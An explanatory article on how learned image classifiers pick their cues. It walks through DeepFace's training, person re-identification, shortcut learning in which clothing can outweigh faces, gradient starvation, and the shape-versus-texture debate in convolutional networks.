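# What image-recognition systems respond to: why a learned classifier can identify people by clothing as well as by face

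## How does a computer learn to recognise a person in a picture?

Image recognition is the use of computers to work out what a picture shows. Its basic tool is the classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of answers, such as cat or dog, tumour or no tumour, or Anna or Ben. Nearly all classifiers now learn from examples. Engineers collect pictures, label each one with the right answer, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule linking pictures to answers.

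The answers record who is in each picture but not how to recognise them, so the rule learned in training may depend on the face, a shirt, a way of standing or the wall in the background. A cue is any property of the picture that a model could use. Which cues a system uses matters in practice because police forces, border agencies and shops already search for people by picture. One in ten US police departments uses face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

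### Pixels, labels and weights

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of its red, green and blue light. A colour picture 152 pixels wide and 152 high is therefore a list of 69,312 numbers. DeepFace, a 2014 face-recognition system from researchers at Facebook and Tel Aviv University, took in pictures of that size. The system is now outdated, but it is a useful example because *DeepFace*, by Taigman, Yang and colleagues, gives nearly every setting of the training run.

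The label, meaning the answer attached to a training picture, is also a number. DeepFace's training set held 4.4 million pictures of 4,030 people, so the labels amount to the numbers 1 to 4,030, and each label adds only a number, such as 2,117, to its picture. Reassigning the numbers among the people before training would produce an equally good system, because the numbers themselves contain no information about people or faces.

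Between the pixels and the label sits a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are its weights. DeepFace has more than 120 million of them. Pixel values go in at one end and 4,030 scores come out at the other, one score *o* per person. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(o_k) / Σ_h exp(o_h)

The loss then measures how bad the output is. If *k* is the number of the right person, the loss for that picture is L = −log p_k. Before training, the weights are small random numbers, so each person gets a probability of roughly 1 in 4,030 and the loss is about 8.3. If the right person's probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The formula has no term for eyes, noses or shirts.

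Training is the repeated adjustment of the weights to bring the loss down. The procedure takes a batch of pictures (128 at a time for DeepFace), computes the loss, and works out for every weight *w* how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η began at 0.01, and the team cut it by stages to 0.0001. The run passed over the whole collection about fifteen times in three days, which comes to something like half a million rounds of adjustment. (The real procedure also carries over some momentum from earlier steps, which changes the speed and not the principle.)

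A network with that many weights can reach a low loss partly by memorising its training pictures, so a fair test uses pictures it was not trained on. Taigman and colleagues held back the most recent 5% of each person's pictures, so the test also covered some ageing. The network picked the wrong person for 8.74% of them. When the team trained the same design on a tenth of the pictures, the error rose to 20.7%, because the network had fitted the peculiarities of the smaller collection.

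An error rate of 8.74% is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would get. Among 4,030 equally common people, a blind guess is right 0.025% of the time; among ten, it is right 10% of the time. Suppose a network picks the right person out of ten in 40% of pictures with the face blacked out. That is too inaccurate for unlocking a phone, but it is four times the chance level, so something outside the face carries information about who the person is.

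Testing on held-out pictures does not always show which features a rule uses. If Anna wears the same jacket in the training and test pictures, a rule based on her jacket can pass as well as one based on her face.

### Known people and strangers

A classifier of this kind can only output one of its 4,030 numbers. Even when the picture shows a stranger, the probabilities add up to 1, so someone in the training set still gets the highest one. This makes the classifier useless for a border gate, where almost no traveller is in the training set.

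The usual remedy is to drop the last layer of the trained network and keep the list of numbers that the layer below it produces, called the embedding. Two pictures of the same person should give similar embeddings, even if neither the pictures nor the person appeared in the training data. Real embeddings are long, but for a simple example, suppose picture A has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), picture B has (0.8, 0.6) and picture C has (1, 0). Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 0.96 for A and B and 0.6 for A and C. With a match threshold of 0.9, the system reports A and B as the same person and A and C as different people.

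Engineers can also train a system directly for this comparison. The Federation of American Scientists describes a procedure that takes two pictures at a time and adjusts the weights to raise the similarity score if they show the same person and lower it if they do not.

Whoever operates the system chooses the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare photographs of members of Congress with other people's mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

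A score also has meaning only on the scale of the algorithm that produced it. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that runs the official tests, has shown this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, each a strong match on that algorithm's scale. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair at 0.562 and failed to match them.

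Verification means checking whether two pictures show the same person. Identification is harder because the system has to search a whole collection. *A Systematic Evaluation and Benchmark for Person Re-Identification* (2016), which compares methods for matching people across cameras, uses the standard terms "probe" for the picture of the person sought and "gallery" for the collection of candidates. The system ranks the gallery by similarity to the probe. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person comes first, so if that happens in 150 of 200 searches, the accuracy is 75%. In a gallery of 50 people with one picture each, a random ranking would score 2% on average.

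Ranking the right person first is easier than giving that match a score above a set threshold. In 2019 NIST reported that, for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to tell the match from a false one without human review. Searches also miss more people when the gallery is larger. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* analysed NIST's September 2026 results, in which the median algorithm missed 0.61% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 640,000 and 10.34% in a gallery of 12 million, at the same permitted rate of false alarms.

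### Where engineers put the face in

In 2014, face recognition systems usually worked in four stages: they detected the face, aligned it, represented it as numbers, and classified or compared the result. DeepFace kept that order, and its first two stages relied on a lot of human knowledge about faces.

A detector first draws a box around the face. Software then locates six points in the box (the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose, and places on the mouth) and rotates, scales and shifts the picture until they sit close to fixed positions. This corrects for a tilted head but not for one turned to the side, so the team also used a three-dimensional model, the average of a set of scanned human heads, on which they had placed 67 anchor points by hand. The software finds the same 67 points in the photograph, estimates the angle of view, cuts the face into triangles between the points and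 warps each triangle to where it would lie if the person looked straight ahead. A correction preserves some of the person's own proportions, because otherwise every face would take the shape of the average head.

The trained network receives its input only after these steps. By then each part of the face sits at a nearly constant place in the grid, so the designers gave several layers separate weights for separate regions. They reasoned that the area between the eyes and eyebrows distinguishes people better than the area between the nose and mouth.

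The team tested DeepFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of web photographs of celebrities, none of whom appeared by name in the training data. The system had to judge whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so random guessing would score 50%. A combination of several DeepFace networks scored 97.35%, and people who judged cropped versions of the photographs scored 97.53%. A single network scored between 95.92% and 97.00%, depending on how much the team tuned the comparison to the test set's own training pairs.

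Taigman and colleagues also measured how much the alignment contributed. Accuracy was 94.3% with the six-point step alone. It was 87.9% with no alignment, using only the centre of the detector's box, since parts of the face could fall outside the crop. When they kept the full 3D alignment but replaced the deep network with a simple classifier working on hand-designed texture measurements, accuracy was 91.4%, higher than the deep network achieved without alignment. All these variants used the face detector, so these results don't show how well a network would do if it had to find the faces itself.

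Accuracy has improved a lot since then. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports NIST's one-to-one results from October and November 2026. With thresholds that allowed one false match in a million, the best algorithms missed 0.14% of true matches between visa photographs and border pictures, and about 3.7% when the picture came from a self-service kiosk.

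A face detector can mistakenly respond to a face-shaped pattern that isn't the intended subject's face. In a release note on its test images, NIST (2021) listed troublesome pictures that included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject.

Systems that work from the whole body have no separate step for the face. They perform person re-identification, which means finding the same person again in pictures from other cameras. For example, if a camera at a station entrance films a woman in a green coat at 9:02, the system might have to work out which, if any, of the thirty passengers filmed on platform 4 at 9:06 is the same woman. *Person Re-identification* (2016), a survey of the field, divides a practical system into person detection, person tracking and person retrieval. A later survey, *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (2020), lists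 five steps for building one: collecting footage, drawing boxes around the people, labelling them, training the model and retrieving matches. Neither list includes finding or straightening a face.

This was a response to poor footage. In an overview of the subject, Wang and Zhao explained that pedestrians in surveillance video are often so small that their facial features blur together and face recognition does not work. Researchers therefore usually assumed that the sightings were close enough in time for clothes and body shape to stay much the same and serve as cues. Engineers still decide by hand that the box should hold a person, but the network gets the coat, the bag, the shoes, the hair, a strip of pavement and whatever is visible of the face, with no indication of which pixels are which.

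### Three claims about networks and faces

The claim that a computer "doesn't know what a face is" can mean at least three things: (a) the network starts with no concept of a face, (b) it never acquires one, or (c) it can use any signal equally well. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Claim (a), about the start, depends on how engineers build the network and where its first weights come from. DeepFace's weights began as random draws centred on zero, although the design around them assumed aligned faces. Re-identification networks almost always start from weights already trained on other pictures, often large collections of labelled objects, as Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) note in *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*. They took 18 such pre-trained models, gave each the same further training on pictures of people, and tested them on a dataset in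 which people change clothes. Rank-1 accuracy ranged from roughly 30% to roughly 60%, and the weights had barely moved from their starting values. For these systems, claim (a) is clear only if "the start" is defined as either before any training or before training on people.

To test claim (b), that the network never acquires a concept of a face, researchers have to examine the trained network and see whether anything inside it responds to faces across different people and pictures. The starting weights cannot settle the question, because training changes what a network responds to. High accuracy cannot settle it either, because the network may recognise Anna by her jacket rather than her face. The Federation of American Scientists observes that makers of commercial systems disclose little about how their products work or what data went into them. Researchers can therefore seldom examine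 those systems in this way, and mainly study networks that academics have built or published.

Testing claim (c), that any signal serves as well as any other, requires keeping the task fixed while changing the signal. Researchers can cover the face, swap the clothes or replace the background, and measure how far accuracy falls each time. The result will depend on the pictures as well as the network. A green coat may identify one passenger on a platform for ten minutes but be no use a month later, and a face twelve pixels wide may be too small to identify anyone.

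## Why does training favour whatever predicts the label, face or shirt?

The loss that trained DeepFace, L = −log p_k, has a short gradient. Call a picture's embedding z, and let each person h have a set of last-layer weights w_h, so that the person's score is o_h = w_h · z. Then

∂L/∂w_h = (p_h − t_h) z

where t_h is 1 if the picture shows person h and 0 if it does not. If the network gives Anna a probability of 0.2 in a picture of Anna, the factor is −0.8, and the update adds 0.8 times z to her weights, scaled by the step size. If it gives her 0.2 in a picture of Ben, the update subtracts 0.2 times that picture's z.

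Training averages these updates over many pictures. At the start each of the K people has a probability of about 1/K, and if everyone has the same number of pictures, the average update to Anna's weights is

(η / K) × (average z in Anna's pictures − average z in all pictures)

Training therefore increases her weight for any entry of z that is higher on average in her pictures than in the whole collection. One entry may respond to the spacing of her eyes and another to green wool. Training also corrects the earlier layers using the same difference, p_h − t_h, which is the only part of the calculation that uses the label.

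With enough data and a flexible enough network, average loss is lowest when the network's output matches the actual proportion of similar-looking pictures that show each person. A cue affects this optimal output only if it changes those proportions, whichever part of the picture it comes from.

### Shuffled pixels and built-in preferences

Renumbering the people only swaps sets of last-layer weights. Scrambling the pictures doesn't change how well a fully connected network learns, on average, as long as the pixels of every training and test photograph are rearranged by the same fixed scheme. This is true even if nobody could find a face in the scrambled pictures. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a separate weight and adds up the results, so rearranging the weights by the same scheme gives the same sum. The first weights are independent random draws, so the rearranged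 set was as likely a starting point as the original one, and every later step of training matches too.

Convolutional networks, the usual design for pictures, slide a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across the picture and use the same weights at every position. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality) and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears (translation). Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way destroys both regularities, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that convolutional networks could still fit the shuffled training pictures.

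Their results also show roughly how much the built-in preferences help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights and a fully connected one with 1.74 million both reached 100% on the training pictures. On test pictures, the convolutional network scored 85.75% and the fully connected one 52.39%. A rescaling step inside the convolutional network accounts for about four points of the gap. Looking for local patterns and treating them the same wherever they appear therefore helps a lot, but it helps as much with a striped sleeve as with an eyelid. DeepFace came closer to building in the structure of a face by using separate weights for separate regions, but it relied on software that had already put the eyes and mouth in fixed places.

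### What networks do with meaningless labels

If the loss depends only on the relation between pictures and labels, one test is to destroy that relation. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and kept the training settings the same. The convolutional network still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on test pictures, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks even fitted CIFAR-10 labels when the team replaced the pictures with random noise. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on real ones.

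So a network of this size can memorise its training set. If a collection of portraits is labelled with random names, the network will learn those names. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the network has learned to use the face, the shirt or any other cue that would work on a new picture.

The experiment does not prove that networks memorise when a real cue is available. The same design scored 9.78% after training on random labels and 85.75% after training on true ones, and memorisation alone could not achieve the higher score. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. They concluded that the networks picked up whatever signal remained and memorised the rest.

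It is still unclear why networks learn patterns that predict the label when they could memorise every training example. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the range of rules these networks can fit is not simple, yet the trained networks generalise well. Deliberate restraints on training, such as a penalty on large weights, help somewhat but do not explain why networks generalise, since networks trained without them also do.

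*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) hypothesises that networks trained on true labels first use the coarse, slowly varying parts of a picture and turn to fine detail later, and that shuffling the labels removes the advantage of the coarse parts. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the inner layers of networks that have memorised shuffled labels still hold information from which a probe can predict the true labels better than the network itself does.

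### Face against shirt, in numbers

A small invented example shows how two real cues compete. There are two people, Anna (label y = +1) and Ben (y = −1). Each picture supplies a face signal of +1 or −1, whose sign matches the label in 95% of pictures, and a shirt signal of +3 or −3, whose sign matches in 75%. The shirt signal is bigger because the shirt covers more of the picture. The score is w · x, and the loss is

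log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

which is the softmax loss for two people written with a single score. Its gradient is −y x q, where q = 1 / (1 + exp(y w·x)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong person.

Both weights start at zero, so q is 0.5 for every picture. The average of y times the face signal is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the face weight is 0.45η after one step. For the shirt, the average is 3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.5, so its weight is 0.75η. The shirt signal's size of 3 increases both this weight and the shirt's contribution to the score, which is 3 × 0.75η = 2.25η, five times the face's 0.45η.

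After that single step, the classifier uses the shirt whenever the face and shirt disagree, and it mislabels 25% of pictures. It would have mislabelled 5% if it had used the face alone.

The shirt's lead is temporary here. Suppose that errors in the two signals are independent once the label is given. At the optimum each cue then contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right:

face: log(0.95 / 0.05) = log 19 = 2.94
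shirt: log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3 = 1.10

The size of the shirt's signal no longer matters, because training has reduced the shirt's weight to 0.37 to compensate. When the cues disagree, the classifier now favours the face, with a probability of 86%. But with a step size of 0.1, the shirt contributes more than the face for roughly the first thirty steps, so a classifier trained for only ten would rely mainly on the shirt.

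If the face and the shirt each predict the name correctly 95% of the time, each contributes 2.94 to the score at the optimum. In a picture with Anna's face and Ben's shirt, the two contributions cancel to zero, and the model assigns each name a probability of 50% because the formula gives no extra weight to the face.

### If everyone wore only one outfit

Now suppose the photographer saw each person on a single day. Both cues match the label in every picture, the odds become infinite, and there is no finite optimum because larger weights can always lower the loss further. Every picture is either (1, 3) for Anna or (−1, −3) for Ben, so every update pushes the weights in the direction (1, 3), and they stay in that proportion however long training lasts. The shirt therefore contributes nine times as much to the score as the face. If Anna later borrows Ben's shirt, the classifier identifies her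 as Ben with high confidence.

No training picture could have corrected the classifier's use of the shirt, because the face and the shirt indicate the same person in every picture. A classifier that used only the face would have fitted the data perfectly, as would one that used only the shirt. The size of the signals and the training procedure determined how much the classifier relied on each.

Adding a few pictures of people in other clothes may not fix the problem. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the same logistic loss. One cue always matched the label, like a perfectly clear face. A second cue, like a usual coat, was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of the training data. Another 298 numbers were pure noise. The trained model classified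 every training example correctly. On test data where the larger cue matched only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than a coin toss, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

When some rule separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the rule with the smallest weights that keeps every example on the correct side of the boundary and at least a set distance from it, though some examples may be much further away than others. A large cue needs only a small weight to provide much of that distance. The model therefore used the large cue for the 900 or so examples where it matched the label, and memorised the other 100 from their noise. In the photograph example, the model would recognise Anna by her coat in nine pictures out of ten and by some accidental speckle in the tenth.

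This result differs from the Anna and Ben example, where training ended up favouring the face, because neither of Anna's cues was perfect and there was no noise to memorise, so the loss had one finite optimum. Real photographs contain a great deal of incidental detail, and a network with millions of weights can usually fit all its training labels. In this respect they are closer to the data of Puli and colleagues, who propose changing the loss so that it penalises distance from the boundary beyond a set point instead of rewarding it. In their linear example, a model that keeps all examples equally far from the boundary must use only the reliable cue, provided there are more examples than numbers in each input.

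### Predictive cues and available cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. Since then, researchers have tried to determine which cue a network will rely on when several are available.

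Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that are easily confused when a cue is called "strong". Predictivity is how often the cue points to the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The shirt in the example has low predictivity and high availability.

To vary them independently, the team generated data from two hidden signals. They scaled one signal up relative to the other, or passed a signal through layers of random nonlinear arithmetic to make it harder to recover. Because the two signals were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would use both to some extent. The team therefore measured shortcut bias as the trained model's reliance on the easier, less predictive signal minus that of the best classifier.

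Linear models were nearly unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear step (such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive cue. For wide two-layer networks, the team also derived an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity.

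Putting the Anna and Ben figures into this rule gives 1 × 1.64 for the face and 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2.02 for the shirt. The rule fits this example only loosely, because the theorem assumes signals that vary in strength and uses several approximations. Still, the result suggests that a nonlinear network could continue to rely more on the shirt than on the face, which the linear model eventually stopped doing.

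Hermann and colleagues also turned the signals into pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the information. A standard convolutional network preferred the shape that covered four times as many pixels, even when that shape predicted the label less well. In a full-length photograph, clothes cover many more pixels than the face, so on this account they have an advantage apart from how reliably they predict the label. How available a cue is also depends on the network's starting weights. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive cues usually favoured the one that was easier to read out from the network before training. In a network pre-trained on objects, the easier cue might well be a bag or a coat.

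### How an early cue blocks a later one

In the Anna and Ben example, one cue can hold back another because the gradient, −y x q, includes q, the probability of the wrong answer. Once the shirt alone gives a picture a score of 4.6 in the right direction, q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The picture then contributes almost nothing to training and moves the face weight only a fiftieth as far as it did at the start, even though the face is as informative as before.

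*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, for the case in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), where they say that feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy loss for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, under assumptions that make the network behave almost linearly during training.

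Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane in two interlocking groups. When no straight line separates the groups, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, just enough for the horizontal coordinate alone to separate them. The network then learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points and ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies made the network use the vertical coordinate again.

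Replacing the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the size of the output scores did help. This method, called spectral decoupling, penalises extreme confidence, so no single cue can drive q to nearly zero and the other cues keep receiving updates.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant cue still works where the system will be used, ignoring weaker cues can keep the system from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. For example, a system that follows a passenger between two cameras for four minutes may lose little by relying on the passenger's coat.

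### When a cue becomes reliable

If early cues crowd out later ones, a shortcut's reliability early in training should matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying an artificial texture over CIFAR-10 pictures. They set how often the texture matched the object's category, then tested on conflict pictures, in which the object and texture matched different categories.

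One set of tests used networks that were already trained and kept fixed, with only a simple classifier fitted on top. When the texture matched the label 10% of the time, which is chance with ten categories, accuracy on conflict pictures was 56.9%. It was still 44.9% when the texture matched 75% of the time. With a perfect match, accuracy fell to 11.4%, and the classifier named the texture's category 85.5% of the time. Most of the drop came when the last exceptions disappeared, much as in the one-outfit case.

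Whole networks trained from scratch were more fragile. Those first trained with an uninformative texture scored 30.5% on conflict pictures, compared with 8.8% for those whose early texture matched the label three times in four. One further pass through shortcut-rich data cut the 30.5% score to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture completely. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures did not help while the texture still predicted the label.

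These overlays are artificial and provide a stronger cue than most clothing would. If the pattern carries over to people, though, a network first trained on everyone in many outfits could lose the benefit when a customer adapts it to footage from a single day. To prevent this, every stage of training would need to include varied outfits.

### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Engineers could remove a shortcut quite easily if it occupied a single layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for such a layer in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025). They divided four kinds of network into six blocks each and trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut, such as a faint digit in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture that usually indicated the category. Then they measured errors on clean test pictures.

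A strong, common watermark raised the error of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 4.3% to 25.3%. No single block accounted for the whole rise in any of the networks. Earlier and middle blocks contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, while the useful cues were lost mainly at the end of the network. About three quarters of ResNet-18's extra error disappeared when the last layer learned from clean data and all the layers below it learned from watermarked pictures.

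So a network can give shortcut answers while its inner layers still hold much of the information needed for better ones. This matters for person recognition, where engineers usually discard the last layer and use the embedding beneath it. However, the networks in these tests had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and some of that information may have come from their earlier training. The networks encoded the watermark fairly early but a link between gender and hair colour mostly in later blocks, and Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that one layer-by-layer remedy will suit every case.

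### What exactly counts as a shortcut

Researchers use the word "shortcut" in at least three ways, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026). Some mean a cue that works on familiar data but fails on data from elsewhere, some mean a cue with no causal connection to the label, and others mean a cue that tiny deliberate changes to the picture can disrupt. A coat can be a shortcut in the first sense for a system that runs for a month, but a good cue for one that runs for ten minutes.

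Li, Gai and Zhang propose a definition that compares two cues through pairs of pictures. With face and shirt it works as follows. Collect pairs with the same face and different shirts. For each pair, write 1 if the classifier gives both pictures the same name and 0 if not, subtract the true answer (1, since it is the same person), and call the average S_shirt. Then do the same with pairs that have the same shirt and different faces, where the true answer is 0, and call the average S_face. The shortcut bias is

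(S_face − S_shirt) / 2

A classifier that uses only the shirt has S_shirt = −1 and S_face = 1, so its bias is 1. A classifier that uses only the face has 0 for both averages, so its bias is 0.

This measurement is usable, but one of the theorems built on it is weaker than it seems. It states that if a fully reliable cue exists, any classifier with accuracy above zero but below perfect has some shortcut relative to that cue. The definition is broad enough to count the classifier's own answers as a "feature", and those always qualify as a shortcut when some of them are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut in a given system is a shirt.

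In the paper's experiment with coloured digits, networks learned the colour quickly and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. The paper's theory predicts that training favours shortcuts when each update is computed from the full training set, and favours the reliable cue when updates use small random batches. The theory assumes squared-error loss and a separate sub-network for each cue, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a system like DeepFace.

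### A different objective

All the classifiers so far learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture. They can stop improving once a few cues settle the label. A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), which is how probable a picture is given the label, and then obtains its answer from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

To do this well, the model has to account for the whole picture, including Anna's face and the wall behind her, so knowing what her coat looks like isn't enough.

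Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are used in many image generators. Their system adds noise to a test picture, tries to remove it once for each possible label, assuming that label is correct, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

They compared it with conventional training on five standard tests. In Waterbirds, where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, accuracy on the worst group of pictures, the one classified least accurately, rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. In a test on hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, against 68.9% for the best conventional method. In a test on toxic comments, which used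 a text model, worst-group accuracy rose by eight percentage points, but accuracy on ordinary data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

Larger conventional networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone does not explain the gain. On the comments, the researchers also measured how strongly each example was still changing the weights as training went on. In the conventional model, the effect of examples that fitted the shortcut soon faded, as gradient starvation predicts, but it persisted in the generative model.

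In a simplified mathematical version, the generative method gave more weight to cues that varied little within a class. It did better than the conventional method when the reliable cue was very consistent, and worse when that cue became noisy. It could therefore help or hurt face recognition, since a sharp frontal portrait gives a consistent signal and a distant, turned head does not.

None of the five tests involved identifying people. Li, Kumar and Pathak also say their method currently takes too much computation to be practical. Their image classifier has to repeat its noise test for every possible label, which is manageable for two kinds of bird but would mean 4,030 repetitions per photograph for DeepFace's training set. The one-outfit collection would also remain a problem, because a generative model would learn Anna's face and her coat but, with no picture of her in anything else, would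 have no evidence that she could take the coat off.

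## Do image classifiers go by texture, shape, colour or background?

Jaguars and leopards have similar bodies but different coats. A jaguar's spots form large rings with a small dot inside, and a leopard's rings are smaller. A network that classifies these cats correctly might therefore be responding only to the coat. Khurshudov (2015) tested this in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* by giving a picture of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network classified the sofa as category 290, which appears to be the jaguar in ImageNet's usual numbering. He reported that several commercial services failed too, although he had turned the sofa on its side for at least one of them.

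Khurshudov reasoned that a cat's outline changes whenever it sits, lies down or turns its back, but its spots appear in nearly every picture. Spotted sofas are so rare in ImageNet that relying on spots from anywhere in the picture adds almost no error in training. More pictures of spotted sofas would correct this mistake, but he expected there would always be other objects with misleading patterns.

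One sofa can't show how classifiers behave in general. It also can't show which property of the print misled them, because a leopard print has typical colours, a fine-grained texture and rings with clear outlines.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to separate shape from texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin or a mass of bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

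The team then used a style-transfer program to make 1,280 images, each combining an object with a texture from another category. To make a cat with elephant skin, for example, the program changes the pixels until a trained network's responses at each place in the image resemble its responses to the cat, and the overall mix of responses, regardless of place, resembles the mix for elephant skin.

Ten people saw each hybrid image, which combined one object's shape with another's texture, for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right answer. Only answers that matched the category of the shape or the texture were scored. The shape accounted for 95.9% of those answers from people, 42.9% from AlexNet, 31.2% from GoogLeNet, 22.1% from ResNet-50 and 17.2% from VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability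 of 64%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface appearance no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 with the same design, trained on the repainted pictures, chose the shape in 81% of cases. The loss would lead us to expect this, because training favours whichever features predict the category.

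Training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to make a network use more than small patches. A modified network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most objects, had the right category among its five highest-scoring answers for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on repainted pictures, the modified network scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

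### Problems with the hybrid pictures

For several years researchers treated the hybrids as the standard test of what a network responds to. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the design. First, the "texture" also carried colours and pieces of outline, so an answer counted as texture might have been a response to either of those. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the white background, while the object's shape appeared in only one place. This favoured texture, because convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions. Third, the human participants chose their answers from icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

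*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background by removing the conflicting texture from around the object while leaving it on the object itself. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised them on the original test. If the score measured how well a network uses shape, the change should have made little difference. So the networks seemed to neglect the cat's outline partly because they were responding to the elephant skin around the cat.

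That experiment used an artificial background. The earlier results on water birds photographed against land suggest that real scenery can also mislead a classifier.

Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the hybrids are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 means perfect agreement.

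The scoring doesn't show how often networks recognise neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their categories, the average network named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of its answers matched neither. The shape share, which is calculated only from the answers that match one of the cues, can also be the same for very different networks. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape share of 80%, as does one that gets 80% and 20% right.

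### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making the cues compete. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

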